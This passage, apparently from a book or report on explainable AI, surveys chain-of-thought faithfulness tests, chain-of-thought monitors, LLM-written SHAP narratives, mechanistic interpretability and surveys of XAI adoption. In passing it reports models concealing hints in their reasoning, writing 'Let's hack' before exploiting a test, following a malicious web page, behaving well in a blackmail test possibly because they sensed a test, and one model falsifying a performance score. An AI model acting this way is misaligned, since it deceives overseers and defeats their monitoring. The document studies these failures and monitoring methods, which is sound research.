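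Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models followed the five hints that consisted of added text in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. They admitted it in 69.7% of these cases, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its rate. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

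| Hint | Cases in which a model followed it | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got the answer by breaking into a database | 3,232 | 79.4% |

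The models thus disclosed hints that involved cheating most often, and social pressure least often. This is a problem for the loan officer, whose prompts are more likely to include social pressure, such as "My manager thinks this applicant qualifies," than a stolen answer key.

A single percentage for a model's honesty means little without the details of the test, because the result depends heavily on what researchers count as admitting a hint. Young's main figures come from an LLM judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", and used a panel of LLMs for the rest. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9% for that hint. A model can mention the professor and then write that it reached the same answer independently,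 which probably explains much of that gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its result in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies.

A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

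### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. An LLM produces an answer through a vast number of simultaneous calculations, and an explanation of a few sentences has to leave out most of them. If the explanation omits the hint, that does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false.

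Zaman and Srivastava first ran the usual test on three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. For many combinations of model, task and hint, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and for one combination, 60% of the time. The reasoning had therefore contributed to some of the answers, even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that a hint can work partly through the reasoning. The professor's opinion may lead a model to write arguments for option B, which then make it more likely to choose B.

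In another experiment they had the models answer each question 128 times, and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint,

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of answers that followed the hint, c is how many of these mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For the professor hint, the figure for Google's Gemma 3 came close to 0.9 with 16 answers, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. For hints in tags or in a visual pattern, more answers hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness about the professor is really incompleteness.

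A model can score well on this measure even if it rarely mentions the hint. If only 10% of its answers do, the chance that at least one of 16 will is still more than 80%. The loan officer normally reads one answer, and she cannot know which of 16 would have given the real reason. The objection also matters less to her than to a researcher. If the chatbot approved an applicant because of her remark about her manager, a list of true but secondary reasons would mislead her as much as an invented one. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that researchers should not dismiss a whole chain of thought because it leaves something out.

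### Tasks that require written reasoning

Following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that harder tasks give a model less opportunity to leave out its reasoning.

Their argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading LLMs. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a late layer's result only if the LLM writes it down as a token and reads it back. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass must therefore go through the text, much as a person needs paper for long division. This fits the results of Lanham and colleagues,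 whose model relied most on written reasoning for algebra problems that it usually got wrong without such reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this *necessity* to write reasoning down from a *propensity* to do so. Propensity is less dependable, because a model may stop doing it or have an incentive to hide something. Even necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The model could write down harmless steps and leave out the incriminating ones, or use words with meanings that readers don't know. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human text.

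A developer can therefore have a second program, called a monitor, read an agent's chain of thought and flag signs of trouble. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious web page. If the bank's loan agent wrote a sentence like the second one, it would be very useful to the bank even if the rest of the text was incomplete. If the monitor finds nothing, the bank has much weaker evidence that all is well, especially for actions that need little planning.

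Researchers call this usefulness monitorability, and Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could easily lose it. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning may drift from readable English. If it rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else. Newer designs may also let models reason internally without words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that developers track legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A capable LLM can score both using few resources, but a well-written false account could also score well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

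### Turning SHAP values into a story

When an LLM describes another model's SHAP values, it only has to report accurately numbers that have already been calculated. This doesn't require any insight into the LLM's own workings.

Many people need help understanding plots that explain a model's output. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR. One participant called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me", and another wanted more detail or examples because they found written text easier than plots.

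Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, developed a method called XAIstories. They trained a random forest on data about, for example, German loan applicants and used TreeSHAP to explain a prediction. They then sent GPT-4 a prompt that

1. described the data and what each feature means;
2. explained how SHAP works, and gave the model's prediction and whether it was correct;
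3. asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction, using only the features with the largest SHAP values, in at most eight sentences and with a summary at the end;
4. listed the value and the SHAP value of every feature.

The third instruction explicitly requires plausibility. The LLM is supposed to make a value like "income: 0.30" understandable, which usually means suggesting why income mattered. The SHAP values don't contain that reason, so the LLM has to supply it from general knowledge.

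Explingo, a system that Zytek and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a second LLM to grade each narrative on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that Explingo's narratives did particularly well on accuracy and completeness but were sometimes too long. Accuracy here means agreement with the SHAP output, so a narrative can get a good grade even if the SHAP values misrepresent the model.

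### What readers prefer and what they understand

Readers generally like these narratives. In a pilot study with 20 people, *LLMs for XAI* (2024) compared narratives with bar charts of the same explanations. Twelve participants preferred the narratives, and four preferred the charts. Eleven found the narratives easier to understand, and five found the charts easier. However, participants reported only their impressions, and the researchers had picked the best-rated narratives from an earlier experiment.

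In one of the surveys by Martens and colleagues, over 90% of people without training in data science found the stories about SHAP values convincing. They saw no SHAP plot for comparison, and a convincing story may be wrong. In another survey, 83% of data scientists, who did see the plots, said they would probably use the stories to communicate with a general audience. Martens and colleagues also produced stories from counterfactual explanations of misclassified photos. Participants wrote their own stories too, and more than 75% found the researchers' stories at least as convincing.

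People can badly misjudge their own understanding. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested LIME and SHAP explanations with 20 participants, who answered questions about two examples and then said which they had found harder. Fifteen said the first, and one of them explained that by the second it was clear how to use the charts. None of these 15 had answered the questions about the second example correctly.

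The most informative survey by Martens and colleagues tested comprehension. Participants imagined working at a bank that used a model to assess loan applicants. They answered four types of question, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story, each time about a different applicant. They had to choose the best summary of the reasons for an assessment, predict what would happen if two features changed, pick the statement that matched the explanation, and decide whether to lend. The first three types had a known correct answer, and people gave it significantly more often with the stories.

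This is real evidence that narratives help people read an explanation, but weaker evidence that they help people understand the model. Choosing the statement that matches a story tests reading, and it is easier when the story mentions only a few features. People cannot reliably answer the second type of question from SHAP values, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a positive value for income does not mean more income would raise the score. If the survey's correct answers followed the signs of the SHAP values, people who made the mistake of reading them this way were marked correct.

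Marusich and colleagues report that better understanding did not make people more likely to agree with the model's decisions. They ran their own experiment to test whether narratives improve decisions. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 cases from real data, deciding either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was correct about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw GPT-4o's explanation of its own prediction, written without SHAP values in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

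None of the explanations made a significant difference to people's accuracy. They did make people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Simple arithmetic shows why this hardly helps. If a is the share of predictions that are correct, a person's accuracy is

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − r₂)

where r₁ is how often the person follows correct predictions and r₂ how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of the predictions are correct and an explanation raises both r₁ and r₂ by five percentage points. The person gains 3.5 points on the correct predictions and loses 1.5 on the wrong ones, so accuracy rises by only two points. If the AI were right less than half the time, accuracy would fall. A useful explanation has to raise r₁ without raising r₂. Further analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may even have made people worse at telling correct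 predictions from wrong ones, though the researchers call these analyses exploratory.

The experiment does not show that narratives based on SHAP would have the same effect, because those start from a calculation about the model. But Marusich and colleagues note that feature-based explanations have also usually failed to improve people's decisions. So a bank should not assume that explanations its staff find clearer will help them catch more errors.

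### Faults that a fluent account hides

An LLM can misreport SHAP values, for example by writing that a feature lowered a score when it raised it. This error is fairly easy to catch. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a method in which a second LLM extracts the claims from a narrative so that a program can compare them with the original table. But the narrative may also contain assumptions that are not in the table, such as why a high income matters, and this comparison cannot check those.

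The comparison also cannot detect faults in the table. In the earlier loan example, the applicant's SHAP values were 0.30 for income and 0.00 for debt. An LLM could turn these into, "Your high income raised your score. Your existing loan made no difference." The second sentence matches the table but is false, since the debt got a zero only because two effects cancelled out. If the prompt limited the narrative to the largest values, as the XAIstories prompt does, the debt would not appear, and the applicant would have no reason to ask about it.

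A chart of SHAP values has the same fault, but readers can at least see that its numbers need interpreting. In a narrative, the language model has already interpreted them. The narrative also leaves out the choices behind the numbers, such as the comparison group and how the software filled in absent features, unless the prompt asks for them. If chance in training decided whether salary or take-home pay got the credit, a narrative about the importance of a good salary would present an accidental result as a general rule.

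A good story can also hide a fault that the attribution had exposed. When LIME highlighted the snow in the husky experiment, most of the students saw that something was wrong. An LLM asked to write a plausible story might explain that "the snowy landscape is typical of a wolf's habitat". This would report the attribution correctly but make a bad reason sound like a good one. None of these studies tested whether narratives make such flaws harder to spot, which would be more useful than asking whether people find them convincing.

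Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, want LLMs to add this kind of context on purpose. They propose Explanatory AI, which would explain to a professional why a recommendation makes sense instead of how the algorithm reached it. For example, when a system recommends changing a patient's medication, a doctor cannot tell from SHAP values of 0.12 for age and 0.15 for kidney function why the new dose is medically sensible. An LLM could relate the recommendation to the patient's history and to standard care. Where appropriate, they would prioritize an explanation that is plausible in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

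This could help a doctor evaluate the recommendation on its merits, much like the arguments for and against that Sarkar recommends. But if someone had entered the wrong kidney test result, a medically correct paragraph about why weak kidneys require a lower dose would make the error harder to notice, while a list of the data the system used would help the doctor notice it. Meske and colleagues intend their approach to complement XAI and recognise that keeping such explanations faithful is an open problem.

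A bank that wants readable explanations can reduce these risks by giving the LLM counterfactuals, which are easier to verify than SHAP values. The bank can check a counterfactual by running its credit model once before it sends the letter. Castelhano's (2025) master's thesis, *Explainable AI*, compared several LLMs as narrators and found that stories based on counterfactuals were highly intuitive for decision-making, while those based on SHAP had more technical depth.

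## What does examining a model's internal workings add?

The tests with planted hints showed that an LLM's written reasoning can leave out the main cause of its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the cause inside the network by trying to find the parts and steps that compute an output. This is like working out what a program does without its source code.

An attribution can show that a sentence influenced a reply, but not what the network computed from it. For example, if the bank's chatbot fails to apply the words "rule out" in its lending manual, the network may never have registered them, or it may have lost the information in a later step. Engineers would want to know which, because a network that doesn't register "rule out" may misread every prohibition in the manual.

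### From image networks to transformers

Around 2020, researchers studying image classifiers began to trace how the neurons in one layer combine the results of the layer before. A neuron that responds to cars may draw on neurons that respond to wheels and windows. They used the term "circuit" for a group of parts that work together to do a job. They also found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a well-known one that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars.

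The same approach works on transformers, but the parts are different. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and the other main parts, the MLP layers, process each list separately. Because the layers add to the list instead of overwriting it, researchers can work out what each part contributed.

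One of the first circuits researchers explained in transformers continues repeated phrases. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later contains the word "Aunt" again. A head in an early layer adds a record of the previous token to each token's list of numbers, so the list for "Sally" shows that it came after "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token that followed the first "Aunt" and makes "Sally" more probable as the next token. An attribution would show only that the first "Sally" mattered, whereas understanding the circuit also lets researchers predict what the model will do with a name it has never seen.

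### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find out which internal parts an answer depends on. It requires two prompts that differ in one fact and lead to different answers. One could be "The applicant has repaid every loan, so the bank says", and the other the same sentence with "no loan". Researchers call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted. They then take four steps:

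1. They run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal values.
2. They run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal value, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved value from the clean run.
4. They measure how far the output moves back towards the clean answer.

A common measure uses d, the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no":

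recovery = (d patched − d corrupted) / (d clean − d corrupted)

If d is 3 for the clean prompt, −2 for the corrupted one and 2 after the swap, the recovery is 4/5, or 0.8. Swapping that head alone can therefore restore most of the effect of the applicant's repayment record.

Like LIME and SHAP, patching changes a part, runs the model again and measures the difference. It can therefore also miss parts that can replace each other, like the two sentences in the manual that stated the same rule. If either of two heads can supply the repayment record, putting a corrupted value into one of them during a clean run changes nothing, but putting the clean value of either head into a corrupted run restores the answer.

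Patching improves on the older methods by replacing the removed part with one from a real run on a similar prompt, which is more realistic than a grey patch or a deleted word.

Patching depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied it to GPT-2 Small, an early LLM, using prompts such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely". They found that a few of the model's 144 attention heads, in layers 8 and 10, strongly favoured the correct next word. But their example of a corrupted prompt differs only in its last word, which is "decrease" instead of "increase". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal values for all the earlier words are identical in both runs, and swapping them has no effect. A better corrupted prompt would change the fact on which the answer depends, for example by replacing "grows"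 with "shrinks".

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that a place in the network matters, but not what the numbers there represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Activating the first and second could mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". With 1,000 neurons, there are 499,500 such pairs. The code breaks down if too many concepts are active at once, since "cat" and "chair" together activate the same three neurons as "cat" and "bread". It can work because any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent.

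A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses this fact to separate the concepts. It is a small additional network that takes a list x of the LLM's internal values, turns it into a much longer list h, and rebuilds the original from that:

h = ReLU(Wₑ x + b), x′ = W_d h

Here Wₑ, W_d and b are numbers set in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second is α times the sum of the values in h, which penalizes every active entry, much as λ penalized every rule in CORELS. With α at 0.1, an entry with a value of 2 adds a penalty of 0.2, so it has to reduce the squared error by more than 0.2 to be worth using. As a result, most entries are zero for any given text.

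A feature is one entry of h together with the pattern of internal values that it adds to the copy. In LIME and SHAP, a feature is instead part of the input. In Tatsat and Shater's example, a question about the capital of France activates features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. Features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts in which a feature is most active and have an LLM write a label for it. They can test the label by raising or lowering the feature while the model runs and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

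These labels can be misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams mapping the same model also got different features. An SAE's results therefore depend partly on how the SAE was trained, and are not simply a list of the concepts in the network.

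Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire thinks researchers gave up on single neurons too soon. He argues that the neuron for foxes and cars responds to pointy objects, because it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times. The neuron could have a quite different role when other neurons are active too.

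### Attribution graphs

In 2025 Anthropic used features to trace how Claude, its own LLM, gets from a prompt to an answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features activated which others. To make one, researchers

1. replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of copying the input;
2. run the prompt and record which features are active;
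3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output;
4. remove the weak connections, so that a readable diagram remains;
5. change some of the features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" that Amodei described is a simple example. IBM's *Mikroskop Anthropic memecahkan kotak hitam AI*, an article in Indonesian, describes a more surprising one, in which Claude wrote a second line of poetry to rhyme with "grab it". The feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written the rest of the line. The researchers could steer what Claude wrote by removing this feature or inserting one for "green".

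A feature attribution for the final word could not have shown this. It would have attributed "rabbit" partly to the earlier words in the line, although Claude had chosen those words to lead up to "rabbit".

An attribution graph still explains a substitute, because it describes the model with transcoders in place of its own layers. Rudin's objection to surrogates applies too, since the substitute can reach the same answer in a different way. The fifth step partly guards against this, because researchers make those changes in the original model. But a graph covers only one prompt, and someone has to interpret it.

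### Do features help with practical tasks?

Google DeepMind reported negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks in 2025, and other researchers had similar trouble. Attempts to use SAE features for tasks such as detecting lies generally did no better than simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten.

A linear probe is one of the simplest methods. To build a probe for lies, a researcher records the LLM's internal values for many true and false statements and fits one weight to each value, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The probe can use all the information in the internal values, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses any information missing from its approximate copy of them.

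A project at Barclays shows both the loss and the case for accepting it. Researchers have tried mechanistic methods on financial tasks since at least 2024, when Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, examined how GPT-2 Small's attention heads handled prompts about possible violations of fair lending law. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond the Black Box*, went further and developed a monitor meant to catch agents that answer from memory when they should look something up, or that are about to do something risky. Ordinary logs show such mistakes only after the agent has made them.

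Before each step, the monitor averages the LLM's internal values over the last 32 tokens and passes them through publicly available SAEs. One probe uses the resulting features to estimate whether the step requires a tool, such as a database search. Another estimates whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The bank's software could then allow the step, send it to a person for review or block it. In one conversation from the test data, the first probe estimated a 0.88 probability that a tool was needed when the user asked for Tesla's income statement, and 0.20 at a later step that needed no new data.

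The analysts tested the monitor on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, two models with public weights. The table compares how often the first probe and a probe without an SAE were right about whether a step required a tool.

| Test data | Model | With SAE features | With the raw internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Same kind as in training | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% |
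| A different benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | 87.6% | 84.7% |
| A different benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | 77.7% | 81.9% |

The simpler probe did better in three of the four comparisons. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this, but prefer the SAE because it lets an auditor see which features led to a warning. That is a good reason if the features make sense, and for the risk probe on Gemma they mostly do. Its strongest features have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". But an auditor who asks why a step required a tool would find labels like "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which explain very little.

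The monitor is most useful for finding missed tool calls. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 343 (34.2%) of the steps that required one, and the monitor flagged about 258 of these failures. It also gave false alarms in 225 of the 966 steps that needed no tool, which may be acceptable if the only consequence is an extra database search.

The risk probe was 90.3% accurate on GPT-OSS, but 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which that program would have missed. But in a trading example from the other benchmark, it rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up an account. A bank would have to adjust the probe to its own tools before using it.

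The researchers also tested the effect of setting the most important features to zero. Zeroing the top ten changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer in four of ten cases. This shows that the probe relied on those features, but as Tatsat and Shater note, it doesn't show that the LLM used them to decide whether to call a tool.

### A shared workspace of words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates a model's internal values into a list of words. It improves on an older technique, the logit lens. At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Tatsat and Shater (2025) used it on GPT-2 with the prompt "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". "Fall" scored higher than "rise" in the first five layers but lower after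 that. The logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers, because they can represent the same information in a different form from the final layer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, for the same token and all later ones:

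J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h is the residual stream. The average covers 1,000 texts and many positions in each, so it captures what an internal pattern generally makes the model more likely to write, not its effect in one particular text. The score for each token is then W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), where norm rescales the values, and the tokens with the highest scores form the list.

The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears on the list partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". This is strong evidence that Claude first identified the animal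 and then recalled how many legs it has.

A model can use the same internal pattern for different tasks. The researchers gave Claude four prompts about France and made the same internal change each time, replacing "France" with "China". Claude then named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that many parts of the brain can access. They don't claim that Claude has experiences.

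To test whether these patterns have a special role, the researchers split Claude's internal representation of various concepts into two parts. The part made up of the lens's patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. The researchers then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and replaced this part with the corresponding part for another item. The new item became one of Claude's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the much larger remainder instead.

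Suppressing the most active patterns throughout a text reduced Claude's performance on multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but Claude could still write fluently and classify a text's sentiment. In another test, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" internally while Claude processed a Spanish passage. Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. The lens can therefore miss processing that strongly affects the output, and a word's absence from the list does not prove that the concept played no part.

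Anthropic also used the lens to look for misbehaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was still reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail. So its good behaviour may have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which its replies alone could not have shown.

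But single words can be hard to interpret. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score, the lens showed "realistic" as it decided to edit the file. Anthropic thinks this probably reflected an intention to make the false data look plausible, but the word alone isn't enough to confirm that. The basic lens also finds only concepts that fit into one token, so it might miss "missed payment", and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers also don't know what determines which concepts enter the workspace. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's own models, but Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

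### Who can look inside?

All of these methods need white-box access, so a bank that rents Claude from Anthropic cannot use them on it and has to rely on what Anthropic chooses to investigate and publish. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a public demonstration, but outsiders can use them only on models whose weights they can read.

Lack of access to model weights is a practical obstacle in finance. A user called ashater, writing as one of the paper's authors in a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 Barclays paper, said that the industry mostly used closed vendor models, which were very hard to validate or interpret. He wanted firms to move to models with public weights so they could apply these methods.

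Even then, a bank needs specialists to interpret the results, and it may have to repeat some of the work when it changes models. Tatsat and Shater warn that features may differ between versions of a model. A bank that only wants to know which page of the manual influenced a reply can get an attribution much more easily.

### A branch of explainable AI or a separate science?

Some researchers treat mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into local explainability, which concerns particular outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which concerns a model's inner workings. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) also counts circuit tracing among explainable AI approaches. The DARPA programme gives this view some support, because one of its teams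 was already matching single neurons to concepts.

Others see the field as closer to a natural science. In O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares his team's work to biology, because they observe which parts of an LLM become active, turn them off and see what changes, as a scientist might do to understand a mouse. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau of Northeastern University reduces the subject to what a network knows and what it uses. Neither question involves a person who needs an explanation. Sawant and Krejčí describe mechanistic interpretability as an extension of earlier work, but they excluded methods that only alter a model's input, as LIME and SHAP do, from their review.

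The two groups also judge success differently. DARPA's teams had to test their explanations on users. Researchers who replace "spider" with "ant" and get "6" have good evidence for their account of the model. Most older methods never had to pass such a strong test of faithfulness, but it doesn't show that a loan officer could use the result. When engineers trace a wrong reply to a circuit and tell the bank what went wrong, they are doing explainable AI by any definition. Research into how networks store concepts has a different aim, and a user study would be a poor way to judge it.

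## Which methods and software are in use now?

Most people who explain a model's outputs still use feature attributions, especially SHAP. Researchers who develop new methods more often study concepts and circuits inside neural networks. The surveys that support these claims are small or cover unusual groups, but their results largely agree.

### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) held between 2023 and early 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove papers mainly about other topics and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each remaining paper.

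Concept-based explanations were the most common topic, at 31% of papers. They describe a model in terms of ideas a person can name, such as "stripes". Mechanistic interpretability followed with 19% and feature attribution with 18%. The categories overlap. For example, a paper on sparse autoencoders can count as both concept-based and mechanistic.

The results for each conference show a change over time:

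| Conference | Mechanistic interpretability | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 18% → 23% | 18% → 11% |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 8% → 17% | 24% → 25% |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20% → 30% | 15% → 15% |

Mechanistic interpretability grew at all three, while feature attribution fell at only one. The difference between their shares was larger at ACL 2025, a language processing conference, where 27% of explainability papers were about mechanistic interpretability and 9% were about feature attribution.

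Half of the 617 papers claimed to be about models that are interpretable by construction, but only 16% were mainly about models other than neural networks. At least a third of all the papers must therefore concern neural networks with some readable part, rather than scorecards or rule lists, so the high share is not clear evidence that Rudin's campaign against black boxes has succeeded.

About 77% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability. While 56% tested faithfulness, only 11% included a user study. DARPA had required its teams to test explanations on people, but few machine learning researchers have done the same. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include.

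These percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%), but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 70% to 96%. The figures for rare categories are the least reliable. If Gemini got 12% of its answers wrong on every question, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if no paper included one. Its errors can't be spread that evenly, because it found applications to speech in fewer than 1% of papers, but the number of errors in the user-study figure is unknown. The lead of concept-based explanations over feature attribution is more reliable, but the one-point difference between mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution is too small to show which is more common.

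### What people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The main results cover the 34 people who had used post-hoc explanations. The table compares their answers with the papers. Each person could name more than one method.

| Kind of explanation | Share of papers | Share of the 34 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 18% | 71% |
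| Concept-based | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |
| Data attribution, which traces an output to training examples | 3% | 9% |

Another nine respondents had used only interpretable models. Seven of them said this had helped significantly with their goals, compared with 15 of the 34. This fits the position of Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, but nine people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

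The 34 respondents mostly wanted to understand patterns in their data (20 people), increase trust (20) or debug a model (18). Only three named compliance with regulations. That is surprisingly few given the legal duties to explain credit decisions, but 24 respondents worked in universities and only six in industry. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how many banks use explanations to comply with the law.

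Eight of the 34 people had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what they expected to see. Fifteen people said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 12 had used a quantitative measure, although researchers have published many.

Interviews with specialists in natural language processing gave similar results. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, most of whom worked in industry. All 15 had used SHAP or LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. They applied these to tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs. One said the methods helped show why a model accepted or rejected an insurance claim. However, 11 said the methods they used did not meet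 their goals.

The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, after ChatGPT became widely known, but most of the projects classified text rather than generating it. Dhaini and colleagues report that the usual methods are infeasible for LLMs because of the models' size. That is fair for a team that has to explain every reply while a customer waits, but too strong as a general rule, since ContextCite can explain a reply with a few dozen runs of the model.

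There is better evidence about companies in finance. For *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, three-quarters of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method of explanation. Feature importance, which ranks features across all cases, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods, so many have probably seen explanations disagree.

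These figures count firms, so a bank with 50 models counts as a user of Shapley values even if it applies them to only one. The surveyed industry also has unusually strong reasons to explain its decisions, so retailers and software companies may use these methods much less.

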